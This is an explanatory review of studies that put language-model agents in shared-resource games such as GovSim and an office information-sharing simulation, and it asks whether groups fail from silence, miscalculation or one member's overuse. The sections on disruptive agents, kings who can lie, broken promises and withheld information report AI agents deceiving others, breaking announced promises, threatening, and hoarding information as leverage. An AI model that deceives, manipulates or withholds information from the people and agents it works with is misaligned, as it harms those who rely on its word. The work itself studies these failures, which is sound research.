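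Piatti and colleagues tested three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Qwen-110B, without talk, with talk, and with talk plus the reminder. Averaged over the three stories, GPT-4o agents lasted 6.1 months without talk, 9.3 with talk and the full 12 with talk plus the reminder. GPT-4-turbo agents lasted 5.9, 6.6 and 11.5 months in the same conditions. Qwen-110B agents lasted 5.9 months without talk and only 4.5 with it, but 12 when the reminder also gave them the right number to discuss.

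Groups that communicate can also agree on too low a limit. In one discussion, GPT-4 agents had taken 49 tons from a full lake, which would have let it refill completely, but one of them still proposed cutting the group's catch to 40 tons. GPT-4o agents that could communicate never depleted the lake, but they landed only about 71 tons each over the year out of a possible 120. With the reminder, from which they could learn how much of their restraint was unnecessary, they landed 117.

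The messages were mostly about how much to take. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort them, and about 62% were negotiation, such as persuading others or seeking agreement. Most of the rest shared facts or proposed solutions. Excuses and punishment together made up about 1%. The sorting was rough, since a human checker agreed with the model's more detailed labels 72% of the time.

The reminder can't fully separate miscalculation from failed coordination, because every agent received the same number. The number corrected errors, but it also gave the agents an obvious rule to settle on and perhaps a reason to expect the others to follow it. The agents could still talk, so the test doesn't show whether the number alone would have been enough.

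### What later runs confirmed

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the work on the lake in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs for each setup. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the reminder, and that smaller ones failed without it. The two claims they tested concerned model size and the reminder, so their replication adds no evidence on whether a lack of communication causes collapse.

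Grouping DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini led the weaker agents to behave more like the stronger ones. This could be because one agent explained the limit to another in conversation. But the agents were also told one another's catches every month, so a weaker model could have copied a sensible number without following the argument for it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to show the weaker agents the catches but not the messages.

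### The same division without a word

If talk helps mainly by giving everyone the same rule, a silent group that finds the rule another way should also do well. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested this in GovSim with the discussion removed. Their agents were five copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a model from February 2026, labelled A0 to A4. Each could see the stock and everyone's past catches. The conditions differed only in a short form that every agent had to fill in before naming its catch.

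One version of the form asked the agent to predict what the others would do and then choose the best response, following the idea of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and intend. The version that Yuan and colleagues propose, which they call theory of scene, asks about the situation instead. The agent considers whether all the agents draw on the same resource or each already has its own part, and whether the job requires everyone at once, separate shares, or stages in order. If one agent's use leaves less for the others, the instructions are to divide the resource and take the share that matches one's label. The instructions don't give the size of the share, so on a full lake the agent has to work out that half the fish must stay in the water and that the other half, split five ways, is 10 tons each.

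The table gives averages over 150 games, 50 for each story. A group that took exactly 50 units every round would harvest 600.

| What the form asks for | Rounds survived, out of 12 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| The most useful action | 3.2 | 155 |
| A prediction of the others | 3.9 | 207 |
| A prediction, plus both questions about the situation | 4.7 | 247 |
| A check that the choice doesn't rest on an arbitrary convention | 7.1 | 342 |
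| Both questions about the situation | 10.2 | 400 |
| Both questions, with the others' past catches hidden | 9.8 | 407 |

Without exchanging a message, agents that asked about the situation harvested almost twice as much as agents that predicted one another. They also kept the resource going for longer, on average, than GPT-4o's talking groups had in 2024. That comparison is loose because the models differ, but it shows that a group doesn't need a discussion to preserve a commons. (The paper reports survival as 85.2%, which is the share of the 12 rounds and not the share of successful runs, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3%.)

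The check for arbitrary conventions also did fairly well, although it contains no instruction to divide anything. An equal split may pass this check more easily than most choices because it treats every agent alike. If so, agents can reach the same rule without communicating in more than one way.

Hiding past catches made little difference to the groups that shared a rule. An agent that takes a fifth of the sustainable yield doesn't need to know what the others took last month, as long as they do the same. This only slightly eases the worry that silent groups in the original ablation failed because they couldn't see the catches, since those agents had no such rule and may have depended more on watching one another.

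### Two ways to ask for too much

Yuan and colleagues looked at first-round requests in the pasture and found that the silent agents that failed did so for different reasons. Agents with no model of the others tended to ask for about half the grass, which is the right amount for a shepherd grazing alone. But when five shepherds each ask for 50 hectares, they request 250 in total from a pasture that has 100. These agents tried to leave enough for the grass to recover, but they miscalculated because they did not account for the other four shepherds.

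Agents that predicted one another's behavior made a different mistake: they expected heavy grazing and took their share before it was gone. Suppose five agents share 100 units, and one expects the other four to take 20 each. If it leaves the remaining 20, the others will probably take them next month, so it takes them now. If all five reason this way, they take everything and every prediction comes true. This coordination failure can happen even if no agent is greedier than the rest.

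The agents in the row with both kinds of instruction had the same advice about dividing the resource as the successful groups, but they also had to predict what the others would do and act on that prediction. They lasted fewer than five rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that the advice could affect the catch only by changing the prediction. An agent that knew the fair share but expected the others to exceed it would still have a reason to rush. If that is what happened, a believable promise might have saved the group, but a reminder about the limit wouldn't have.

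When Yuan and colleagues dropped the successful form's question about who owned what, the agents still divided the resource equally, but they often divided all of it. On a full lake, that gives each fisher 20 tons and leaves no fish to breed. Total harvest fell from 400 to 242. The agents shared a rule, but it was the wrong one, as when five people agree on 12 tons each because of an arithmetic mistake.

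The same mistake occasionally appeared with the full form. In games extended to 120 rounds, half of the pasture groups had collapsed by round 12 and half of the river groups by round 28. Those groups had usually taken almost exactly the sustainable half until a single round in which the agents divided the whole resource, causing a permanent collapse. If the risk of collapse were the same every round, those figures would correspond to about 5.6% a round in the pasture and 2.4% on the river.

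Discussion might catch such an error if one agent had the right number and could persuade the rest. But these agents are copies of one model, and together they took nearly everything in the rounds that caused the collapse, so many of them must have made the same error at once. This makes discussion among them a weak check on their arithmetic. A group of different models, or of people, would be more likely to include someone who noticed the error.

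The long games on the lake went much better. The groups kept the stock full until the last rounds and then emptied it, which was the profitable choice because they knew when the game would end. They followed their rule for more than a hundred rounds without the early rush that strict game theory predicts when selfish players know which round is last.

### When equal shares aren't possible

An equal division becomes harder to follow as a group grows. Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the resource at 100 units. With theory of scene, survival held steady up to 20 agents on the lake and in the pasture, and groups of 50 still lasted more than half of the 12 rounds. Groups using any other method had nearly collapsed by then.

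With 100 agents, a fair share of the sustainable yield is half a unit, but agents can only take whole units. The group survives only if 50 agents take one unit each and the other 50 take nothing. They can't reliably do this by each tossing a coin, because the total would exceed 50 in about 46% of rounds. Any shortfall below a full stock would then double each round if the agents kept taking 50 on average.

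Labels offer a better solution. Agents with odd numbers could harvest in odd rounds and agents with even numbers in even rounds, much as the reinforcement-learning fishers of Danassis and colleagues took turns by following a meaningless number. But this works only if every agent picks the same scheme. In another of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two copies of the model had ten steps to collect eight objects, and whenever both reached for the same object, neither got anything for that step. With randomness turned off and identical descriptions, they finished in time in only 0.7% of games. Calling one the leader and the other the follower raised that to 100%, even though the labels didn't assign objects to either copy.

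Some of the collapses in large groups were software failures, so they don't show how well the agents could have cooperated. With 100 agents, predicting everyone's actions took so much text that one prediction method failed to produce a usable decision 48% of the time, because the answer ran out of space or the program couldn't read it. The agent then made a default move.

### Talk, or a rule that everyone expects

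These results suggest that a group needs a shared rule more than it needs conversation. The rule also has to set the right limit, and the agents have to follow it rather than act on a fear that the others won't. Communication can help with all of this but doesn't guarantee any of it. GPT-4o's fishers discussed and agreed on a limit that was too low, and Qwen-110B's groups lasted longer without communication.

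The theory of scene experiment doesn't establish that communication is unnecessary. The researchers gave five copies of the same model the same instructions, which is close to letting them confer before the game began. Agents built by different companies wouldn't start with that advantage. The experiment also had no version in which the agents could talk, so it can't show how much discussion would have added to the rule, or whether discussion alone would have replaced it.

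The study is also limited evidence about the best current models, because it used a fairly small model with extended reasoning switched off. In the plainest condition, the resource lasted only 3.2 of 12 rounds. A model from 2026 can therefore still fail the task when agents can't communicate, but a stronger model with time to reason might find the rule without a form to prompt it.

A rule that works without communication also depends on everyone following it. Suppose four fishers each take a fifth of the sustainable yield every month, while another fisher always takes 20 tons. The four take 10 tons each in the first month, 8 in the second and 5.6 in the third, as the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 to 56. By the fourth month only 27.2 tons are left, and the five empty the lake. The rule would have preserved the fish indefinitely if all five had followed it. To save the lake, the four would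 have had to notice the other fisher's catch and cut their own to 7.5 tons each at the start, an adjustment that a fixed division doesn't make.

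## Language-model groups with one disruptive agent

Piatti and colleagues tested how language models in GovSim would cope with a member that ignores the group's rule. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, which gave them time to settle on a sustainable catch. A fifth agent then joined, instructed to maximize its own profit and to be indifferent to the others' welfare.

Groups with one disruptive agent had a survival rate of 33.3%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary groups of five, and their average survival time was 6.6 months instead of 9.3. The average harvest per agent fell from 66.0 units to 34.8, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. Each condition had only fifteen runs, so the difference in survival rate is between five successes and eight, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 46% of the time. The fall in equality is too large to dismiss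 as chance.

In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and smaller ones afterwards, because the original four talked it into restraint. The newcomer was greedy, but it also hadn't seen the group's history and didn't know about their earlier agreements. The discussion may have worked by telling it the rule, if ignorance caused the first large catch, or by persuading it that even a selfish fisher needs fish next month, if greed did. An experimenter could test these explanations by comparing a greedy newcomer that has read the history with a well-meaning one that hasn't.

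Four fishers can each take 12.5 tons from a full lake, but five can take only 10 tons each, so the original members might have had to cut their catches by a fifth to accommodate even a well-meaning newcomer. The comparison with groups that had five members from the start doesn't account for this.

### Six ways to be uncooperative

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one agent in a GovSim group uncooperative from the beginning. They gave it one of six behaviors:

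- **Greed:** it takes more than its fair share.
- **Deception:** it makes cooperative-sounding promises while planning to break them.
- **Threat:** it demands a large share and warns the others not to resist.
- **Punishment:** it imposes costs on agents that break the rules or compete with it, even if it also hurts itself.
- **Moving first:** it acts early, so that the others have to accept worse terms.
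- **Panic buying:** it overharvests because it fears that the others are about to.

Everyone in GovSim harvests at the same time, so moving first presumably means taking a lot in the opening months. Before each run, a language model wrote several plans for what the agent should take and say each month. The researchers' program picked the highest-scoring valid plan and adjusted it during the game.

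The table compares fully cooperative groups with groups that had one uncooperative member. The figures for the latter are averages over the six behaviors.

| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Survival rate, all cooperative | Survival rate, one uncooperative | Units per agent, all cooperative | Units per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
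| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini's groups preserved the resource for all 12 months when everyone cooperated, but for only 5.2 months with one uncooperative member. According to the paper's abstract, cooperative agents achieved perfect stability, but only the two GPT models did. Mistral-7B's groups emptied the resource in the first month even when everyone cooperated, so adding an uncooperative agent could not shorten its survival. Survival time fell by 50% to 83% according to the paper's text, but by zero to 75% according to its table.

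The paper describes groups of four, but its harvest figures fit groups of five. When Mistral-7B's agents emptied the 100-unit resource in a month, they took 20 units each. Perhaps the researchers added the uncooperative agent to four others.

Of the six behaviors tested with GPT-4.1-mini on the lake, greed and moving first ended the fishery fastest. Threats and panic buying came next, and deception took longer. Punishment was the least damaging, because the punisher held back until another agent exceeded its limit. A threatening agent was about as harmful in the pasture and on the river as on the lake, so the damage doesn't seem to depend much on the story.

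### Whether taking does more harm than lying

Each behavior combines a harvest with a set of messages, and no condition changes only the messages, so this ranking cannot show whether an agent does more harm by taking than by lying. The deceptive agent also plans to defect, so its groups may have lasted longer because it took less or started later, not because its lies were harmless.

In the sample plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the greedy agent takes 25 units a month and tells the others that it is taking the maximum and doesn't care about tomorrow. Under the offset rule, the others could keep a full lake from shrinking by catching no more than 25 tons between them. So if the agent followed this plan, the others had a warning and room to respond, and the group's collapse would show that they didn't cut their catches by enough.

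The agent may not have followed it. If the agent took 25 tons a month and three others each took 10, the lake would go from 100 tons to 90, 70 and 30, and run out in the fourth month. With four others, it would run out in the third. The paper describes the survival times for greed and moving first as near zero, which suggests that the greedy agent took more than 25 tons or that the others also raised their catches. The first explanation seems more likely, because the agent was instructed to choose the highest amounts possible and to deplete the area as quickly as it could. An agent that wanted only to maximize its own catch over a year would not do that, so this condition partly tests sabotage.

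The comparison between greed and threat comes closest to testing the effect of speech. The threatening agent's instructions set its catch at 25 units a month, the same as in the sample plan for greed. The threatening agent also warned that it would take everything if anyone opposed it. Groups with a threatening agent lasted longer than groups with a greedy one. The threat may have made the others cut back, which would mean that a hostile message protected the stock. Or the threatening agent may have kept to 25 units while the greedy one didn't. Monthly catches for each agent would settle this, but the published results are averages.

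Those averages give a rough idea of who took the fish. With an uncooperative member, GPT-4.1-mini's groups had a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. If the other members took equal amounts, the uncooperative agent must have taken about half of the total catch, when a fair share would have been a fifth or a quarter. This is good evidence that the disruptive agent's overfishing caused a large part of the harm, but it does not show how much the others would have taken if they had known what was coming or trusted one another.

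The punishment plan can cause the overuse it is meant to prevent. In the sample plan, the punisher takes 6 to 8 units a month and warns that if anyone takes more than 8, it will take 40 every month from then on. But agents in the cooperative GPT groups took an average of 10 units a month without harming the resource, so a harmless catch could trigger the punishment. The lake could then stay full only if all the other agents together took no more than 10 units a month.

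Three annotators checked thirty runs, five of each type, for the intended behavior and found it recognizable in all but one. In the paper's text, the exception is a panic-buying run, but in its table, it is a deceptive one. If the table is right, one of the five deceptive runs they checked contained no recognizable deception.

### The same overharvester, with and without talk

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding greed constant. It used a version of Harvest with six apple trees, and every test included a bot that had learned to pick apples unsustainably. The rest of the group were either people or GPT-4 agents, tested with and without communication. When communication was allowed, the people spoke to one another while playing, and the GPT-4 agents sent short text messages.

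The researchers also removed apples at random, between one and three times per game. Each time, every apple on a tree with more than one left had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed. They scored each group on how well it withstood and recovered from these shocks. The score combined the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players ate, and how long they waited between apples.

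Being able to talk helped the GPT-4 groups at every level of shock. Their scores fell sharply as shocks became more severe when they couldn't talk, but groups that could talk still scored well in several of the intermediate cases and did badly only when shocks were both frequent and large. People scored higher than the GPT-4 groups whether or not they could talk, and talking helped them only slightly.

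An agent that constantly overharvests doesn't necessarily ruin a commons, even when the rest of the group can't communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also ran a test with people only, in which they made the games four times longer and slowed the apples' growth. About 60% of the trees were still standing at the end, whether or not the players could communicate. They suggest that people left the last apple on a tree alone, while the GPT-4 agents tended to eat it, after which the tree never grew back. If that is right, the GPT-4 groups' main weakness was that they failed to protect the trees that produced new apples, and communication partly made up for it.

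People and GPT-4 agents mostly shared information about their surroundings, and seldom proposed a collective plan or made an agreement. The messages may therefore have helped the GPT-4 groups by letting agents tell each other where apples were running low. In GovSim, by contrast, most of the messages were negotiation.

The bot followed the same strategy in every game, but it may not have taken the same number of apples. Harvests were slightly less equal when the others could talk, and the researchers think this was because the group kept the bot away from the trees. If so, talking helped partly by reducing the bot's harvest, so even this design doesn't fully separate overuse from failed communication. The researchers also silenced the rest of the group, not the bot. Every scored game included the bot, so the scores don't show how much damage it did.

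### When one agent has more power

The disruptive agents described so far had the same rights over the resource as everyone else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment with people to test what happens when one language-model agent has more rights than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The money left at the end of a round doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round.

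Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all four agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, one of them is a boss, who has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round and can lie about it. The others see only the announcement. The table shows the average number of rounds the pool lasted over five runs.

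| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Equal agents mostly sustained the pool, even though the game gives them no way to discuss it. Giving one agent the last move shortened survival by about three rounds on average. Removing that agent's limit shortened it by almost four more, and letting the agent lie shortened it by less than one more. In a larger set of eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

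The limit matters so much because of the offset rule. A full pool can sustain a total of $60 a round. A boss who takes the full $30 leaves $30 for the other three, who can preserve the pool by taking $9 each. A king can take more than $60, and then the others can't preserve the pool even by taking nothing. The difference was clearest for GPT-5, whose groups lasted all 12 rounds with a boss but fewer than four with a king.

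This also means the experiment probably understates the harm done by lying. GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B already lost the pool in the first two rounds with an honest king, so a lie could hardly make things worse. When Borah tested whether the models could spot false announcements, o4-mini caught every one, but its groups still lasted only 1.2 rounds. The peasants, as he calls the ordinary agents in the king games, gain little from detecting a lie if the king can empty the pool anyway.

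Borah did not hold the king's harvest constant when giving the king the power to lie. Averaged over the eleven models, kings that could lie took 13.5 percentage points more of what the others had left. The share taken by GPT-4o's king rose from about 30% to 48%. Some of the extra damage was therefore ordinary depletion, and kings that could lie may not have done so every time.

Many of these kings acted against their own interest. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever everyone leaves in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20 points and the pool refills, so repeating this for 12 rounds earns him 240 points. When Borah asked the models directly to choose between taking everything and a sustainable strategy that paid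 more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. As with Llama-3-70B in GovSim, they could find the right answer when asked but didn't act on it in the game, which looks more like miscalculation than deliberate greed.

Power didn't always lead to collapse. GPT-4o's king took little until the last round, when there were no later rounds to protect. Gemini-3.1-Flash's king took about 15% of what remained, and its pool never collapsed. The equal agents' success is also less impressive than it looks, because restraint is easier here than in GovSim. Money left in this pool earns everyone money immediately, whereas fish left in GovSim's lake earn nobody anything until someone catches them.

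### Promises that models break

A group can't rely on an agreement if its members readily break their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. Each player makes a public announcement, then privately chooses what to do. In one game, each player catches between 0 and 5 fish, and the lake collapses if the total is too high.

On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of the scenarios. The rate was nearly the same in groups of three and groups of five. In games with only two possible actions, models took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise.

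However, a broken promise doesn't always harm the group. If the announced catches would together destroy the lake, a fisher who takes less than he announced breaks his promise but may save the lake. Shi and colleagues classified each broken promise by whether it helped or hurt the agent and whether it helped or hurt the group. The fishing game was the only one of the six that allowed all four kinds. Most broken promises helped the agent that made them, but models that broke promises at similar rates differed greatly in how often they also harmed the others by doing so.

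The researchers assigned every promise the models announced, so that all nine models would face the same choices, and then asked each model what it would do. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't choose. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. That is plausible, though a model that chose its own promise might also pick one it was likely to keep.

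Reputation also mattered little, because the game, unlike fishing on the lake, ended after one round. The 56.6% therefore measures how readily models go back on a statement when there is no penalty for doing so, and can't be used to predict how often fisheries will collapse.

In most of the deviations, the model's written reasoning showed no awareness that it was breaking a promise, according to another model, GPT-5.1, which judged more than 20,000 examples. If the models simply recalculated the best move and ignored the announcement, some apparent deceit in a group may be closer to inattention, though the effect on a listener who believed the promise would be the same.

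*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied false statements in a longer game in which agents build industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere. In some versions, agents had to declare whom they would attack next. These declarations lowered the risk of extinction, even though agents sometimes lied without permission and kept fighting. Giving agents permission to lie increased bluffing and misdirection more than outright betrayal. Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained reduced both depletion and lying.

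So a group can still do better with a channel that carries some lies than with no channel. But the declarations were about attacks, not how much of the biosphere an agent would use, and any agent could lie. The researchers had also falsely told the agents that green energy would regenerate the biosphere, so miscalculation was part of the design.

### The missing comparison

These studies don't include an agent that harvests fairly but is silent or lies, which would be the most informative test of communication. The experiment would compare this agent with one that overharvests and says so. Four scripts would be enough for a first test on the five-fisher lake: three from the two-by-two design and one for a fair agent that lies. The table shows how each script would affect a full lake, assuming that the other four fishers take 10 tons each unless a message persuades them to take a different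 amount.

| Scripted agent | Takes | Says | If the others act on the message | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and honest | A fifth of the sustainable yield | "I'll take my fifth." | The lake lasts | The lake lasts |
| Fair and silent | A fifth of the sustainable yield | Nothing | – | The lake lasts |
| Fair and lying | A fifth of the sustainable yield | "The lake can bear 12 tons each." | Collapse in month 3 | The lake lasts |
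| Greedy and honest | 20 tons | "I'll take 20 tons." | The lake lasts | Collapse in month 3 |

If the others believe the liar and take 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 84, then 55.2, then 3.4, which is below the 5-ton limit. The liar never takes more than its share, yet the fishery collapses in the same month as one with a greedy fisher whose warning nobody heeds. Either agent could therefore be the more destructive, depending on how the group responds to what it hears.

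As in the two-by-two design, a program should set the scripted agent's catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes a fishing simulation in which one prompt asks agents to be honest and another allows them to conceal their reasoning or manipulate what they say in public. The prompts vary honesty, but agents in both conditions still choose their own catches. The rate at which the fish multiply changes at random from month to month, which is useful because it lets an agent make a false claim about the safe catch that the others can't disprove with arithmetic.

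The greedy agent also has to give its warning in time. In GovSim, agents fish before their first discussion, so an honest overharvester would take its first 20 tons before it could say anything. The fishery simulation in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) solves this by opening with a round in which agents can talk but not fish.

Finally, the experiment needs many more runs than these studies used. An experimenter would need about 95 runs of each script to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the survival rate from 53% to 33%, the drop seen in the newcomer test. Piatti and colleagues had fifteen runs in each condition.

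## Withheld information when nothing can be used up

On the five-fisher lake, silence does damage only when it leads someone to take too many fish, so every collapse involves overuse. Information, unlike fish, isn't used up when it is shared, since someone who tells a colleague a sales figure still has it. If a group does badly because its members don't share facts it depends on, depletion can't be the reason.

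Yadav, Black and Sourbut built a simulation of this kind for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Ten agents, all copies of one language model, play office workers for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with ten of its own. Each agent always has two tasks to do, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random from the 100. The chance that an agent's own ten pieces cover a given first task is about 1 in 19,000, so agents have to ask each other for information to complete almost any task.

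A public directory lists which agent holds each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can make as many requests, send as many replies and submit as many finished tasks as it likes, at no cost. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but agents earn nothing for sending information. Agents can also send false values, which halve the revenue from the recipient's task at no loss to the sender.

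The instructions tell every agent to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate. An agent that follows them should answer every request. A purely selfish agent would have no direct reason to share or to withhold, so this isn't a social dilemma.

The best strategy is to request every missing piece of information, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling. The average was slightly above 200 because agents sometimes already held what a new task needed.

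### Automating one side

A group may fall short of the ceiling because its agents are unwilling to share information, or because they are bad at asking for it and submitting their work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, a program requests every missing piece on each agent's behalf and the agents decide whether to answer, which is meant to test willingness to share. Automatic replies test competence: a program truthfully answers every request, but the agents still have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

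The table shows the tasks that each model's groups finished, as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
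| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of a model that can do the work but doesn't share information. Its groups finished about a sixth of the possible tasks, and did no better when the program sent the requests automatically. When they made their own requests and the program sent the replies, they came close to the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups answered nearly every automatic request, and their shortfall at baseline came mostly from requesting too little.

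GPT-4.1-mini did badly no matter how much help it had. When its agents did everything themselves, they submitted only 11% of the tasks for which they already held all four pieces. Formatting errors may explain some of these failures, since a submission had to begin with a fixed phrase and name every piece exactly.

All eight models date from 2025, so their scores provide little information about the strongest current models. The scores are also weak evidence for the first half of the paper's title. General ability was almost unrelated to performance (a correlation of 0.16), but with only eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

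Researchers can also study this problem by forbidding some kinds of message. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a game in which two agents place objects in bins, and each knows only some of the rules for where they go. In different versions, the agents can volunteer rules, share them only when asked, do both, or exchange nothing and guess where some objects belong. Comparing these versions shows how much each kind of message helps the group, whereas automating a message shows how much the group loses when agents handle it badly.

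### The model that did worse with help

The result for o3-mini is hard to explain as withholding. Its groups finished about 103 tasks when they had to do everything themselves, but only about 35 when the program made their requests for them. Automating the requests shouldn't reduce output. These agents had also shared enough information at baseline to reach half the maximum, so the result can't be evidence of a fixed unwillingness to share.

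Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall with automatic requests to withheld, delayed or altered information, but the agents still had to submit their own tasks. With automatic requests, o3-mini's agents submitted 61% of the tasks that were ready, compared with 95% at baseline. These unsubmitted tasks explain part of the drop. Even if the agents had submitted all of the roughly 58 tasks that became ready, they would have reached 28% of the ceiling, still well below 50%.

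They also answered fewer requests, 76.5% instead of 94.6%. A modest drop can matter a lot because each task needs four pieces. If each request has a 76.5% chance of an answer, all four succeed only 34% of the time. But the program asks again every round, so missing answers should mostly cause delays. The response rate may not have fallen at all, because another table in the paper puts the baseline at 70.5%.

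Unwillingness to share information alone explains GPT-5-mini's results even less well. When requests were automatic, its agents answered 65% of them, up from 45%, but finished half as many tasks. They submitted 71% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95%.

The agents may have lost track of their own work. Messages in o3-mini's groups rose from roughly 450 a run to 820, so an agent may have overlooked a finished task while handling other agents' requests. It may also have forgotten what it was waiting for because it hadn't written the requests itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups came close to the ceiling while exchanging about 630 messages, so heavy message traffic alone doesn't stop every model. An experimenter could test this explanation by automating both requests and submissions, so that the agents only had to reply.

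The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini thoughts came from runs that averaged 27 tasks, far below its baseline of 103, so its agents almost never wrote about holding back even when their groups did badly. A search for set phrases can miss other ways of expressing the same intention, but the difference is very large.

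*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* says in its lay summary that many models "refused" to help. That is a reasonable description of o3. One o3 agent called a piece of information worth 100 "a great bargaining chip," although every task paid the same regardless of the values of its pieces. The agent was bargaining, but it also seems to have misunderstood what the piece was worth. Bargaining may still help a selfish agent finish its own tasks sooner if the others insist on trades. For o3-mini, the evidence points to confusion at least as much as to refusal.

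Even for o3, withholding was only part of the problem. At baseline, its groups had all the pieces for about 77 tasks but submitted only 34 of them. With automatic replies, they submitted every task that was ready, so they were able to do it. Having to decide what to share seems to have interfered with the rest of their work.

### Instructions, payments and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

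- **Explicit instructions** told the agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they were ready.
- **Payment for sharing** gave the sender $1,000 for each piece it truthfully shared, a tenth of what a finished task earned.
- **Hiding progress** removed the board showing every agent's revenue, along with public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

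The table shows the average number of tasks finished, out of a possible 204 or so.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
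| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

Payment nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if its agents had been withholding information because they had no reason to share it. But the share of requests they answered rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks they submitted rose from 45% to 77%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from agents completing work they could already have finished, which the payment didn't directly reward. Perhaps agents focused more on their tasks once they stopped haggling.

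Explicit instructions helped GPT-5-mini more than payment did, although the automation test had classed it as a model that withholds information. Its output doubled when the instructions said that cooperating meant answering requests. Its low output seems to have come more from failing to work out what the goal required than from unwillingness, much as some models in GovSim overfished until a reminder gave them the sustainable limit. The models' responses to the remedies didn't match the automation test's classifications, so a designer who doesn't know why a group is failing might as well try the instructions first, since they cost nothing and improved every model's average.

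The results for hidden progress are harder to interpret because the researchers removed three things at once. GPT-4.1-mini doubled its output but still finished only about an eighth of the possible tasks. Agents may have done better because they stopped comparing themselves with others, or because they no longer reread their old bargaining plans. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to losing useful signs of the group's progress, but the results varied enough between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

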